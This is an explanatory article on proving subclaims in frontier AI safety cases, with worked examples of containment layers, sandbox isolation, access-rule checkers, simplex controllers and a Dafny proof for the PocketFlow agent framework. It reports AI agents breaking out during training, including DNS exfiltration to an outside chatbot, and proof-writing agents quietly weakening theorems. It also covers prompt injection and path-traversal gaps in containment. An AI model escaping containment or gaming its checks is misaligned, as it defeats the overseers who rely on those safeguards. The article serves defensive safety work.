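# Formally verified subclaims in AI safety cases

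## Safety cases, formal proofs and where the two meet

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety among the fields that have since adopted it. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been working out how to write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

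Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or design has a stated property. In a safety case, it can support subclaims, the narrower claims on which the top claim depends. Most subclaims about an advanced AI system are too vague or too dependent on the outside world to prove, but a few concern ordinary software around the AI model and can be proven. A proven subclaim is one that a rigorous proof supports, whether or not the proof is machine-checked. The proof is always about a mathematical model of the component. A residual claim is one that the case still needs but no proof supports. Some people who work on AI safety see proven subclaims as the strongest parts of a layered argument, while others think nearly all the risk lies in the residual claims.

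### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim concerns safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument consists of small steps, each of which justifies one local claim from evidence, lower-level subclaims, or both. Each subclaim needs its own step, until everything rests on evidence.

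In one of Rushby's examples, an engineer might argue that an aircraft component is safe by showing that it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. The engineer must also assume that there is no fourth mode of operation. If there is one, the component can be dangerous even when all three subclaims are true. Rushby treats such assumptions as ordinary subclaims, because a claim in this kind of argument holds only if everything beneath it holds.

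A step in a safety case is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and inductive if its premises give good reason for the conclusion but leave some room for error. Rushby expects safety cases to contain inductive steps and to fall short of proof as a whole, so including a mathematical proof in a safety case does not make the case itself a proof.

Two graphical notations are widely used. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, draws the argument as a diagram and emphasizes its overall structure. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, uses similar diagrams but puts more weight on the written justification for each step. Rushby complains that both leave parts of their meaning undefined, so the person who writes a subclaim and the person who relies on it may understand it differently. This matters a good deal for proofs,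 because a proved statement has an exact meaning that someone has to express in a diagram whose boxes contain ordinary English.

A safety case can easily omit the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. A proof placed directly beneath a claim would have the same defect, because the proof is evidence and the case still needs an argument for why a result about a mathematical model applies to the running software.

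### Safety cases for frontier AI

Early researchers on safety cases for frontier AI borrowed the definition from older industries and asked what arguments could support such a case. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Its researchers have since produced a template for "inability" arguments, which are arguments that a model lacks the skill to carry out a serious cyberattack. They have also sketched a "control" case, which relies on safeguards around the model without trusting its intentions.

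Developers then published documents of their own. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on sabotage risk with reviews by two teams, and largely agreed with their criticisms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of the form of a safety case. It sets out the argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, several with numbered subclaims. The wording is probabilistic throughout, with harm described as "low", a kind of misalignment as "very unlikely" and a threat as "likely to be mitigated".

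Outside review of these arguments has been uneven. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a section of Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects, among other things, to the sample size and framing of a staff survey used as evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as described but had little means of checking the evidence itself.

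OpenAI adopted the term "safety case" after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it asks for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only training, not deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

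The review procedure is more demanding than the word "aspirational" suggests. According to 卜 in the Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, the training team has to answer it, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

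Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, think that much of the research behind these efforts uses the term "safety case" without following the method. Their main objection is that frontier AI researchers mostly assess whether a model is safe to release only after it is finished, and rely on tests that found nothing alarming. Aerospace engineers also test engines, but they base the safety case largely on design decisions made years earlier to reduce the chance of harm. The objection seems fair for the models, but it has less force against the software that contains them, because engineers can still design that software with a safety argument in mind.

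*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, alongside others such as tests, expert judgement and field data. It also describes why the traditional approach fits large models badly, because nobody engineers such a model line by line to a specification and developers discover its capabilities after training. Without a statement of what a component must do, there is nothing to prove. A network filter has such a statement, or can be given one, so proofs can enter the safety case there.

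### What a formal proof establishes

An engineer might want to verify a small program that lets an AI agent send at most 300 messages during a test. The engineer first writes a model, a mathematical description of the program's possible states and of every step it can take. Here the state is a pair of numbers, the number of messages sent so far (*n*) and a counter (*c*). Both start at zero. When the agent asks to send a message, the program checks whether *c* is below 300. If so, it sends the message and adds one to both numbers. Otherwise it does nothing.

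The next part is the specification, a precise statement of what the component must do. Here, it requires *n* ≤ 300 in every state the program can reach.

The proof uses induction on the steps to show a slightly stronger statement, "*n* = *c* and *c* ≤ 300". At the start both numbers are zero, so the statement holds. Now suppose it holds before some step. If *c* is 300, the step changes nothing. If *c* is less than 300, both numbers rise by one, so they are still equal and *c* is still at most 300. The statement therefore holds after any number of steps, whatever the agent asks for and in whatever order. For real software the argument may be thousands of lines long, and engineers use a program called a proof checker to confirm each line.

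Testing gives a different kind of support from proof. If a thousand test runs all stop at 300 messages, the tester has to infer that other runs would too. That inference gets weaker as the range of inputs grows. A request with only 64 bits of free content can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years. A proof covers all of these values, provided they are in the model.

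Writing the specification is often harder than it looks. The Insider describes Control Room, an OpenAI service that can halt any research task. Before a model generates a response, the software running it requests permission from the service. The software stores permissions for a short time, so generation can continue for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop a model. The system as reported therefore fails the obvious specification, that a model generates nothing after that decision. A provable specification would have to include the 35 seconds, and a separate argument would have to show that the delay is acceptable.

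### The trusted base

Suppose the programmer of the 300-message limit stored the counter in a single byte, which holds only the numbers 0 to 255. After 255 the counter goes back to 0, so it never reaches 300 and the program sends messages without limit. The proof is still valid for its model, but the model lets whole numbers grow without limit and the deployed program doesn't. One test with 301 requests would have caught the fault, which is a good reason to keep testing software after proving something about it.

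The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in the deployed system. It includes the match between model and program, the proof checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the hardware, and any unproven code that could interfere with the component, such as an operating system that resets the counter on a restart. It also includes the specification. A limit of 300 messages doesn't limit their length, so if the purpose was to stop an agent from sending out a large file, the agent could still send the whole file in one message, even if the program and hardware worked perfectly.

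Engineers can shrink the trusted base, for instance by proving the property of the compiled code so that the compiler no longer has to be trusted, but they cannot eliminate it. Reviewers should therefore ask for a list of the assumptions behind any proof in a safety case.

### A worked claim: no data leaves the test environment

Developers test AI agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep whatever the agent does away from the outside world. A natural claim for a safety case is that an AI agent under test cannot send data outside its test environment. Between the agent and the world sits a containment layer, software that carries out or refuses the agent's actions according to a written policy. The claim splits into four subclaims:

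1. The containment layer refuses every action outside the policy.
2. Every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through that layer.
3. The policy is the right one: it permits only what the testers meant to permit.
4. The permitted actions are harmless: no combination of them carries data out.

If all four are true, the top claim follows. Any effect on the outside world must have come through the layer (2), and therefore from an action within the policy (1). The testers therefore meant to allow it (3), and nothing they meant to allow carries data out (4).

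Only subclaim 1 is a natural candidate for proof. The layer can be a fairly small program, "outside the policy" has an exact meaning once someone writes the policy as a rule, and engineers know how to prove such properties.

Subclaim 2 is about the whole installation. Proofs may help with parts of it, such as the isolation between two processes on one machine, but someone still has to list every channel through which an effect could travel, and no theorem guarantees that a list of physical and software channels is complete. Even a mundane channel can matter. In the September 2026 incident at OpenAI, a model reached the live internet during training through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. The Insider reports that the model used DNS requests to contact an outside chatbot. A lookup can carry data in the requested name, because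 whoever runs the server that answers for a domain sees every name requested under it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach in under 15 minutes. If lookups go around the containment layer, subclaim 2 is false. If they go through it because the policy allows them, the problem is with subclaim 3 or 4. Subclaim 1 could be true, and proved, in both cases.

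Subclaim 3 compares a written rule with what people intended, and intentions are not in a form that a proof checker can read. Subclaim 4 depends on how clever the agent is and on what happens to its output. For example, testers must let the agent write up its results, and someone reading them might paste a passage into an outside system.

### Two roles for a proof

In the argument above, the proof supports one of several necessary subclaims. The probability an assessor gives to all the subclaims being true can be no higher than the probability they give to the least certain one. If they give subclaim 2 a probability of 90 per cent, a proof that raises subclaim 1 from 99 to 99.9 per cent still leaves the probability that all are true at 90 per cent at most. Subclaim 1 still needs strong support, such as a proof, because without it the argument would have another weak point.

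A proof can also serve as a second argument leg, a separate line of argument for a claim that other evidence already supports. Suppose testers have sent the containment layer a million forbidden requests and it refused them all. That record supports subclaim 1 without any proof. If a proof is added and either leg turns out to be flawed, the other may still support the subclaim.

Anthropic's August report appears to use both structures, though with judgement and experiment in place of proofs. Four subclaims support its claim that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the particular training processes, and an alignment assessment. Each is worded more weakly than the main claim ("unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely"), so they can support it only in combination, as legs. The report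 divides another claim, that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated, by type of harm and by whether the harm arises from internal or external use, so a gap in any one part leaves some harm uncovered.

The same proof can have different roles at different levels of one safety case. For subclaim 1, it is one of two lines of evidence, alongside the test record. For the top claim, it supports only one of four subclaims that must all hold, and the argument from those subclaims may be one of two arguments for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems. A long record of failed attempts would support the top claim directly, without splitting it into four, and the attempts might reveal a channel that the four subclaims don't cover.

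A second leg adds less if both legs could be wrong for the same reason, which safety engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose the testers took their million forbidden requests from the same written policy that served as the specification for the proof. If somebody added an address to that policy by mistake, the tests would not include requests to that address, and the theorem would permit them.

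## Choosing which subclaims to prove

Of the four subclaims about the sandboxed agent, only one was a natural candidate for proof: that the containment layer refuses every action outside the policy. A real safety case can have dozens of subclaims, and its authors can't afford to prove things about all of them. A good candidate passes four tests:

- Engineers can state the property in terms of the component's inputs, outputs and internal state.
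- The component has a narrow interface, meaning that the rest of the world has few ways to affect it.
- The code is small and rarely changes.
- A hazard depends on the property, so that real harm could follow if it failed.

An engineer can write "the layer opens connections only to addresses on this list" as a formula about inputs and outputs, but nobody can do the same for "the agent never misleads the testers", because that would require a rule for deciding whether each possible output is misleading.

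A narrow interface matters because a proof has to cover every way of using the component. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a software library whose automated test opens a handle (a reference to some resource), reads from it once and closes it. A proof about that sequence might earn the library a "verified" label, but it wouldn't apply to a program that reads twice. *Pre-QED* instead proposes proofs that cover every "well-behaved" client. That is still too weak for containment, since a misaligned agent may make calls in an order that no well-behaved program would use. The proof has to cover any sequence of calls, which is much easier when there are only a few kinds of call.

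Every change to code can break a proof about it, which is one reason to prove subclaims about the software around an AI model. Developers replace models every few months, while a network filter can stay the same for years. A proof about the filter still holds when the model is replaced if it assumes nothing about the model's behaviour.

Authors can easily forget to check whether a hazard depends on the property they prove, because the easiest components to verify are often ones that hardly matter. Experts do seem to think that some provable properties matter. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks areas of AI security by importance, based on input from more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and civil society. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third, and formal verification of security properties, such as the prevention of unauthorized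 exfiltration (taking data out), came ninth. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents and could gain from both recommendations.

### Isolation

Isolation lets an agent's programs interact only with the containment layer, which supports the subclaim that every outside effect passes through that layer.

The best-known verified component of this kind is seL4, a kernel with roughly 9,000 lines of C. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program can use. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code behaves as an abstract specification describes. Later proofs showed that one program can't read or change another's data unless the system's configuration allows it. These proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and leave out timing channels, through which one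 program can get information about another from how long operations take.

A hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Researchers at Columbia University moved the security-critical part of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into a small core. In 2021 they published a proof that this core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data.

WebAssembly is a program format designed to confine code to its own block of memory. Researchers have proved safety properties of the design, and some have built compilers with machine-checked proofs that the machine code they produce stays inside the block. The runtimes in everyday use are larger and have mostly not been verified. A WebAssembly program can also call functions that its host supplies, and if one of them opens network connections, the sandbox won't stop the program from using it.

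Isolation does well on all four tests if the developer uses one of these small systems. Ordinary software containers share the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no comparable proof. The AI model needs specialised chips with large, unverified drivers, but the commands it issues can run on a separate machine with a verified kernel. That kernel would still enforce whatever access rights the engineers configured, and it would not have protected against a DNS misconfiguration like the one at OpenAI.

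### Filters and access rules

The containment layer also needs a rule for which actions to allow. Engineers can often prove that a filter enforces a rule about the form of an action, or about who has permission to take it. It is much harder to prove that a filter enforces a rule about what a text means.

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, provides a good example of a rule about permissions. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids a kind of request, based on who is asking, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that any applicable policy that forbids the request overrides all those that permit it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs of both rules and of five other properties, for example that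 the order of the policies makes no difference and that evaluation always finishes. The proofs are in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs.

The theorem about forbidding policies applies only to policies that are satisfied. If a policy causes an error during evaluation, say because someone wrote "pwner" for "owner", Cedar ignores that policy. A forbidding policy with a typo may therefore forbid nothing, and a permitting policy can allow the request without contradicting the theorem. Another of the seven proofs covers most of this gap. It shows that evaluating a policy never causes a type error if Cedar's validator has accepted the policy and the request matches the schema, a declaration of the data types the application uses. A safety case that relies on the theorem about forbidding policies needs both conditions as further subclaims.

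A bigger gap lies between the proved model and the deployed program. The Lean model has 1,673 lines, while the Rust production code has 15,693. Disselkoen and colleagues did not prove that the two agree. Instead, they send the same randomly generated inputs to both, usually millions in a daily six-hour run, and check whether the outputs differ. This method and related tests found 21 bugs, compared with four found while writing proofs. One of the 21 was in an outside package for reading IP addresses, the kind of code a network filter depends on.

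Cedar can also help with the residual claim that the policy is the right one. A tool translates Cedar policies into formulas for an automated solver, which can determine whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, someone rewrites the rules of a to-do list application, and the solver finds an intern who could see their own lists under the old rules but not under the new ones. Encoding and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average. The solver can't determine what the testers intended, but it can give them a definite answer about what their policy allows.

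Permissions on single actions don't stop every attack. If an agent is allowed to read and send email, hidden instructions in a message can lead it to forward a confidential file without exceeding its permissions. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses this by tracking where data came from. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, with no access to tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those labels before every action.

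CaMeL looks like a good candidate for proof because the rule "data with this label goes only to these recipients" is exact and an interpreter is ordinary software. Its designers argued that it was secure by design but did not publish a machine-checked proof of the interpreter. Such a proof would still leave some attacks open. For example, a malicious email could make the second model extract a false date, and the labels on that date would still be correct.

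*BEAVER* (2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a language model's output satisfies an exact rule, such as containing no email address. The calculation starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, then repeatedly extends the unfinished reply to which the model assigns the highest probability. It adds the probability of each finished reply that satisfies the rule to the lower bound, and subtracts the probability of each reply that breaks the rule from the upper bound. If replies with a total probability of 0.6 have satisfied the rule and replies with a total of 0.3 have broken it, the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.7. The bounds are valid whenever the calculation stops.

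Each calculation covers only one prompt, though, and an attacker can choose another. The better subclaim for a safety case is normally that a check between the model and the outside world blocks violations for every prompt. Engineers can usually add such a check and prove that claim if a program can check the rule.

Developers also need filters for harmful meaning, such as classifiers that block instructions for making weapons. These are neural networks trained on examples, and nobody has written a formula that separates dangerous text from harmless text, so they have no specification comparable to Cedar's. Researchers can prove narrower facts about some networks, for instance that small changes to an input don't change the answer, but that answer can still be wrong. Engineers can also prove that every output goes through the classifier and that the system blocks any output with a score above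 a threshold. That is worth proving, but developers still have to measure the classifier's error rate by testing.

### Bounded controllers

Some components have to keep a quantity, such as a temperature, a speed or a sum of money, within a limit. An AI system may do this more efficiently than a simple program, but engineers usually can't prove that it will respect the limit. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets a complex controller run most of the time and keeps a simple one ready to take over.

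Suppose an AI system controls the flow of water into a tank, and the level must never exceed 100 centimetres. The level can rise by at most 2 centimetres a second, and the inlet valve takes at most three seconds to close from any position. The simple controller just closes the valve. The level starts at 92 centimetres or lower, and the arrangement then works as follows:

1. Once a second, a monitor reads the level.
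2. If the level is 92 centimetres or lower, the AI system keeps control for the next second. The level can reach 94 at most in that time.
3. If the level is above 92, the monitor gives control to the simple controller, which closes the valve. The level can rise by at most another 6 centimetres while the valve closes, so it never passes 100.
4. When the level is back at 92 or below, the monitor can return control to the AI system.

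The threshold is 92 centimetres, which is 100 minus 6 for closing the valve and 2 for the second between readings. More generally, the monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if the simple one could still keep the system safe whatever state the system reaches before the next check. The proof relies on physical facts about the tank, the valve and the sensor, but not on how the AI system makes decisions. If the sensor can read 1 centimetre too low, for instance, the threshold has to drop to 91.

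Researchers have extended proofs of this kind to running code. VeriPhy, a set of tools from 2018, takes a model of a vehicle and its controller that has been proved safe and produces machine code, along with a proof connecting the code to the model. The code also monitors whether the vehicle behaves as the model assumes. If the vehicle behaves differently, for example because its brakes are weaker than assumed, the safety theorem no longer applies.

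The simplex arrangement suits dangers that build up at a known maximum rate, but many dangers from AI agents don't build up that way. An agent can leak a password in one message, which leaves no margin for a monitor to step in. If an agent can send ten messages a second and keeps running for 35 seconds after a decision to stop it (the maximum delay reported for OpenAI's Control Room), it can send another 350 messages. A check before each message, like the 300-message counter, avoids this problem. The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. Closing a valve is safe in the tank example, but stopping an agent halfway through a database change could itself do damage.

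### The cost of a proof

For a long time, proof was too expensive for nearly all software. The proof of the seL4 kernel, which has about 9,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Roughly 11 of those went into the kernel's own proof, and the rest went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

However, the number of lines in a program is a poor guide to the effort of proving something about it. In Cedar, the model of the components that evaluate policies and authorize requests has 897 lines and needed 347 lines of proof. The validator's model has only 532 lines but needed 4,686 lines of proof, because its main property is much more complicated. Someone choosing a subclaim should therefore estimate the effort from the theorem as well as the program.

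AI systems that write proofs have changed these estimates. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, described an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker of the Move programming language. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, which would make it four to five times faster. Engineers can also verify more kinds of code than before. In 2024 the Cedar team decided against proofs about its Rust code because the tools weren't ready. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Lean proofs about new Rust code in a cryptographic library that Windows uses.

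A striking example is Google DeepMind's verification of parts of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. DeepMind announced it on 10 November 2026. Its researchers worked with AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. AI agents then wrote and audited the proofs. The researchers say the process took four weeks, for a task that "historically takes expert teams years" (ETV Bharat, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026).

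According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proofs apply to a compiled version of the code, so they don't depend on the compiler. The researchers also reintroduced two previously fixed bugs into a copy of the code, and ETV Bharat reports that the system produced a machine-checked proof that each altered version was insecure. These proofs are better evidence than a failure to prove the altered versions secure, because an AI system can fail to find a proof for many reasons.

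Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the proofs cover how two people set up an encrypted conversation and how their keys change during it. The proofs assume that the low-level cryptographic functions work, and they don't cover whole phones or apps. Tom's Hardware makes the result sound broader, calling it a "complete formal proof" and concluding that "Signal is safe", though the same article concedes that the proof probably wouldn't catch a version of the app with added code for copying messages. About 6.5 million lines of Lean rest on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. A reviewer would need to read nearly three times as many lines as there are in seL4's C code.

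We also can't properly compare the project's four weeks with seL4's 20 person-years, because we don't know the size of the team or the computing bill. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google would not disclose what the project cost, and that the researchers acknowledged a head start from earlier verification of smaller parts of Signal's code. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was a long way to go before the method could scale to all the world's software.

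Cryptography is also an unusually good subject for proof, because published standards and protocol documents already describe in detail what the code should do. Even so, the DeepMind researchers wrote that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications" (quoted by Tom's Hardware). People writing a containment policy have no such documents to start from. Even in cryptography, CyberScoop reports, Apple couldn't formally verify every aspect of its own code with the available tools and used conventional tests for the rest.

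Proofs by AI agents need an extra check because an agent that can't prove a theorem may quietly change the theorem, weaken a definition or add an unproven assumption, and the file may still compile. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes a defence for proofs about the timing of real-time systems. A separate process, which the agents can't influence, checks that the original statement is unchanged and that the proof establishes it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) takes a similar approach to whole programs that agents write and verify without human code review. People still have to trust the proof-checking kernels, the compilers, a few parsers and the specifications.

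Cheaper proofs make the size and stability of the code less important, since agents may be able to repair a proof when the code changes. They do nothing for a property that nobody can state, and they make it easier to spend effort on theorems that no hazard depends on. The candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Provable property | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel or hypervisor | One program can't read or change another's data without permission | Wrong configuration, faulty hardware, timing channels |
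| WebAssembly sandbox | Code stays within its own memory | Functions supplied by the host; unproven runtimes |
| Access rules, as in Cedar | No request succeeds without a permitting policy | Deployed code only tested against the proved model; policy may be wrong |
| Information-flow interpreter, as in CaMeL | Labelled data reaches only permitted recipients | No machine-checked proof of the interpreter; extracted data may be false |
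| Probability bounds on model output | The chance of satisfying an exact rule lies between two numbers | Covers one prompt at a time |
| Classifier of harmful meaning | Every output goes through the classifier | No specification of harm |
| Simplex controller | A quantity stays within its limit | Physical assumptions; harm from a single action |

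## Proving that a containment layer enforces its policy

In May 2026, two researchers published a machine-checked proof that a containment layer enforces its policy whatever action the AI model chooses. The layer is part of PocketFlow, a framework for building AI agents, which carries out the model's chosen action and returns the result so that the model can choose again. The researchers call their method containment verification and say that, to their knowledge, this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework. The work is a workshop paper, and the framework is very small, at 100 lines according to its documentation, Pocket Flow.

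A developer describes a PocketFlow agent as a graph of nodes connected by labelled arrows. Each node does one task, such as asking a model what to do next or reading a file, and returns a label when it finishes. The proof is about the loop in the framework that then follows the matching arrow to the next node.

The researchers wrote it in Dafny, a programming language in which engineers state what the code must do alongside the code. They write a precondition (a "requires" clause) for what must be true before a piece of code runs and a postcondition (an "ensures" clause) for what must be true afterwards. Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds after every run that met the precondition.

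### The AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Nobody can write an accurate mathematical model of how a large language model chooses its actions, but the proof doesn't need one. The researchers fix a list of action types, each with typed fields. "Read a file", for example, comes with a path, which is a piece of text. The proof assumes that the AI can return any value of these types at any moment. Verification engineers call this assumption "havoc", because the verifier discards all information about a value and has to consider every possibility.

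The result therefore applies whether the model is well-behaved, misaligned, or following malicious instructions from a web page. It also covers an AI that plans ahead and adapts to what it sees, because each run produces some sequence of actions and the proof covers all sequences.

The drawback is that the proof can't rely on the model behaving well. It also doesn't show that the agent is useful, since a layer that refused every request would satisfy the same policy.

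### States, events and the policy

The proof describes the software as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and a set of possible steps. In each step, the system is in a state *s*, receives an action *a*, produces an event *e*, and ends in a state *s′*. The event is whatever crosses the boundary to the outside world. If the layer rejects an action, the event is a "stutter", meaning that nothing happened. Every state has a step for every action, so the transition system covers every request the AI can send.

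The policy is a predicate Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), a statement that is either true or false of each step. PocketFlow's policy has three conditions:

- The system reads a file only if its path is under a chosen folder, the workspace.
- It calls a tool only if the tool is on an allowlist.
- It takes another step only if the loop hasn't reached its limit.

Suppose the workspace is `/work`, the allowlist contains a calculator and a search tool, and the limit is 20 steps. If the AI requests `/work/notes.txt` after three steps, the layer reads the file and records the path. If it requests `/home/keys.txt`, the layer produces a stutter, which also satisfies the policy because the policy restricts the layer's actions, not the AI's requests. The predicate includes the state because the layer's response can depend on earlier steps. For example, the layer would respond differently to the request for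 `/work/notes.txt` after 20 steps.

Checking each action before it takes effect is an old idea in computer security. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) traces it to the "reference monitor" that Anderson described in 1972. In the paper's version for agents, the monitor intercepts each tool call, computes the resulting state, and runs the call only if the policy allows that state. The PocketFlow proof adds a guarantee that no path through the checking code bypasses the check.

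### Two models and a refinement

Proving the policy directly about detailed code would be awkward, so the researchers use two transition systems. The abstract model describes little more than the boundary: which files the agent has read, which tools it has called, and how many steps it has taken. The concrete model follows the framework's loop, with extra bookkeeping such as a history of past steps. The researchers then prove that the concrete model refines the abstract one, which means three things:

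1. Each starting state of the concrete model corresponds to a starting state of the abstract model.
2. Whenever a concrete state corresponds to an abstract state, and the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding end state.
3. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

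The researchers define "corresponds" exactly, using one relation between concrete and abstract states and another between concrete and abstract events. They define these relations mostly by writing functions that translate the detailed version into the simple one.

The second condition tends to fail at first because of states that can never occur, such as a history of five steps with a step counter of three. The proof needs an invariant that rules these states out. For PocketFlow, the invariant includes the facts that the history's length equals the step count and that the count never exceeds its limit. The 300-message counter needed "*n* = *c*" for the same reason.

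### The theorem and its induction

The theorem has two premises: every run of the abstract model satisfies the abstract policy at every step, whatever actions arrive, and the concrete model refines the abstract one. It follows that every run of the concrete model satisfies the concrete policy at every step, whatever chooses the actions.

The proof takes any run of the concrete model, with any AI choosing the actions, and builds a matching run of the abstract model one step at a time. By condition 1, the two models start in corresponding states. Whenever they are in corresponding states and the concrete model takes a step with the AI's chosen action, condition 2 ensures that the abstract model can take a step with the same action, after which their states correspond again. The construction can therefore continue for as long as the concrete run does.

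The result is an abstract run that uses exactly the actions the AI chose. The first premise covers every possible sequence of actions, so every step of this run satisfies the abstract policy. Condition 3 carries that over to each step of the concrete run, which completes the proof.

The general theorem is fairly easy to prove. Nearly all the work is in establishing its two premises for a particular piece of software, and a new framework would require repeating that work.

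### What the researchers ran

The researchers had AI models do most of this work through a seven-stage pipeline, which is itself a PocketFlow program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification and the proofs. A model that can see the code might write a specification that merely redescribes it, which the code would satisfy even if it were unsafe. The pipeline therefore normally hides the implementation while the model writes the safety property. The researchers call this an information barrier.

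Before the final verification, each specification has to pass three quality checks:

1. Dafny must be able to parse it and check its types within 30 seconds.
2. The pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification demanded too little.
3. An AI model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification must fail again.

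The experiment tested two workflows, an agent that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering a question. Each ran with and without the information barrier, making four runs. Every path through the two workflows passed all three checks, and Dafny then accepted every final proof. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

These figures are encouraging for a framework with four kinds of action, but four runs on two workflows are too few to show how often the pipeline would fail on others. The researchers say the next test is an interface with dozens of kinds of action and more complicated rules for moving between nodes.

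The researchers used Dafny to translate the loop into runnable Python. This avoids one weakness of Cedar, whose engineers wrote the production code separately and tested it against the proved model. But the guarantee covers only the translated loop, so a developer who installs the ordinary PocketFlow package doesn't get it. When the researchers tested the translated loop with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

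### What the theorem assumes

The proof removes the AI model, its training and its prompts from the trusted base. The following remain:

- *The policy.* It has to express what the developer actually wants to prevent.
- *The translation between the two models.* If it turned a file deletion into "nothing happened", the abstract policy would never apply to deletions.
- *The code that turns model output into typed actions.* A parser reads the AI's text, and the proof assumes that the parser delivers only values of the listed types.
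- *Dafny itself*, both the verifier and the compiler that produces the Python code.
- *The running system.* The models leave out concurrency (several things happening at once), timing, side channels and hardware faults.
- *Effect exclusivity.* Everything the agent can do to the outside world has to go through the verified loop.

The published theorem requires each recorded path to start with the workspace folder. On most operating systems, two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so `/work/../home/keys.txt` starts with `/work` but leads to `/home/keys.txt`. If the rule compares only text and nothing resolves the path first, the layer can allow access to the keys without violating the theorem. Security engineers call this path traversal. A specification can rule it out, but only if someone thinks of the problem first. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, report a tool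 that generates Dafny code that provably avoids it.

The theorem's biggest assumption is effect exclusivity, the second subclaim from the sandbox argument. Developers can easily break it by accident in PocketFlow, because the framework has no built-in tools or connections to AI models. They write their own in Python, and any of that code can open a network connection without going through the loop. The paper's exceptions also include calls into other programming languages, bugs in the Python runtime and vulnerabilities in the operating system.

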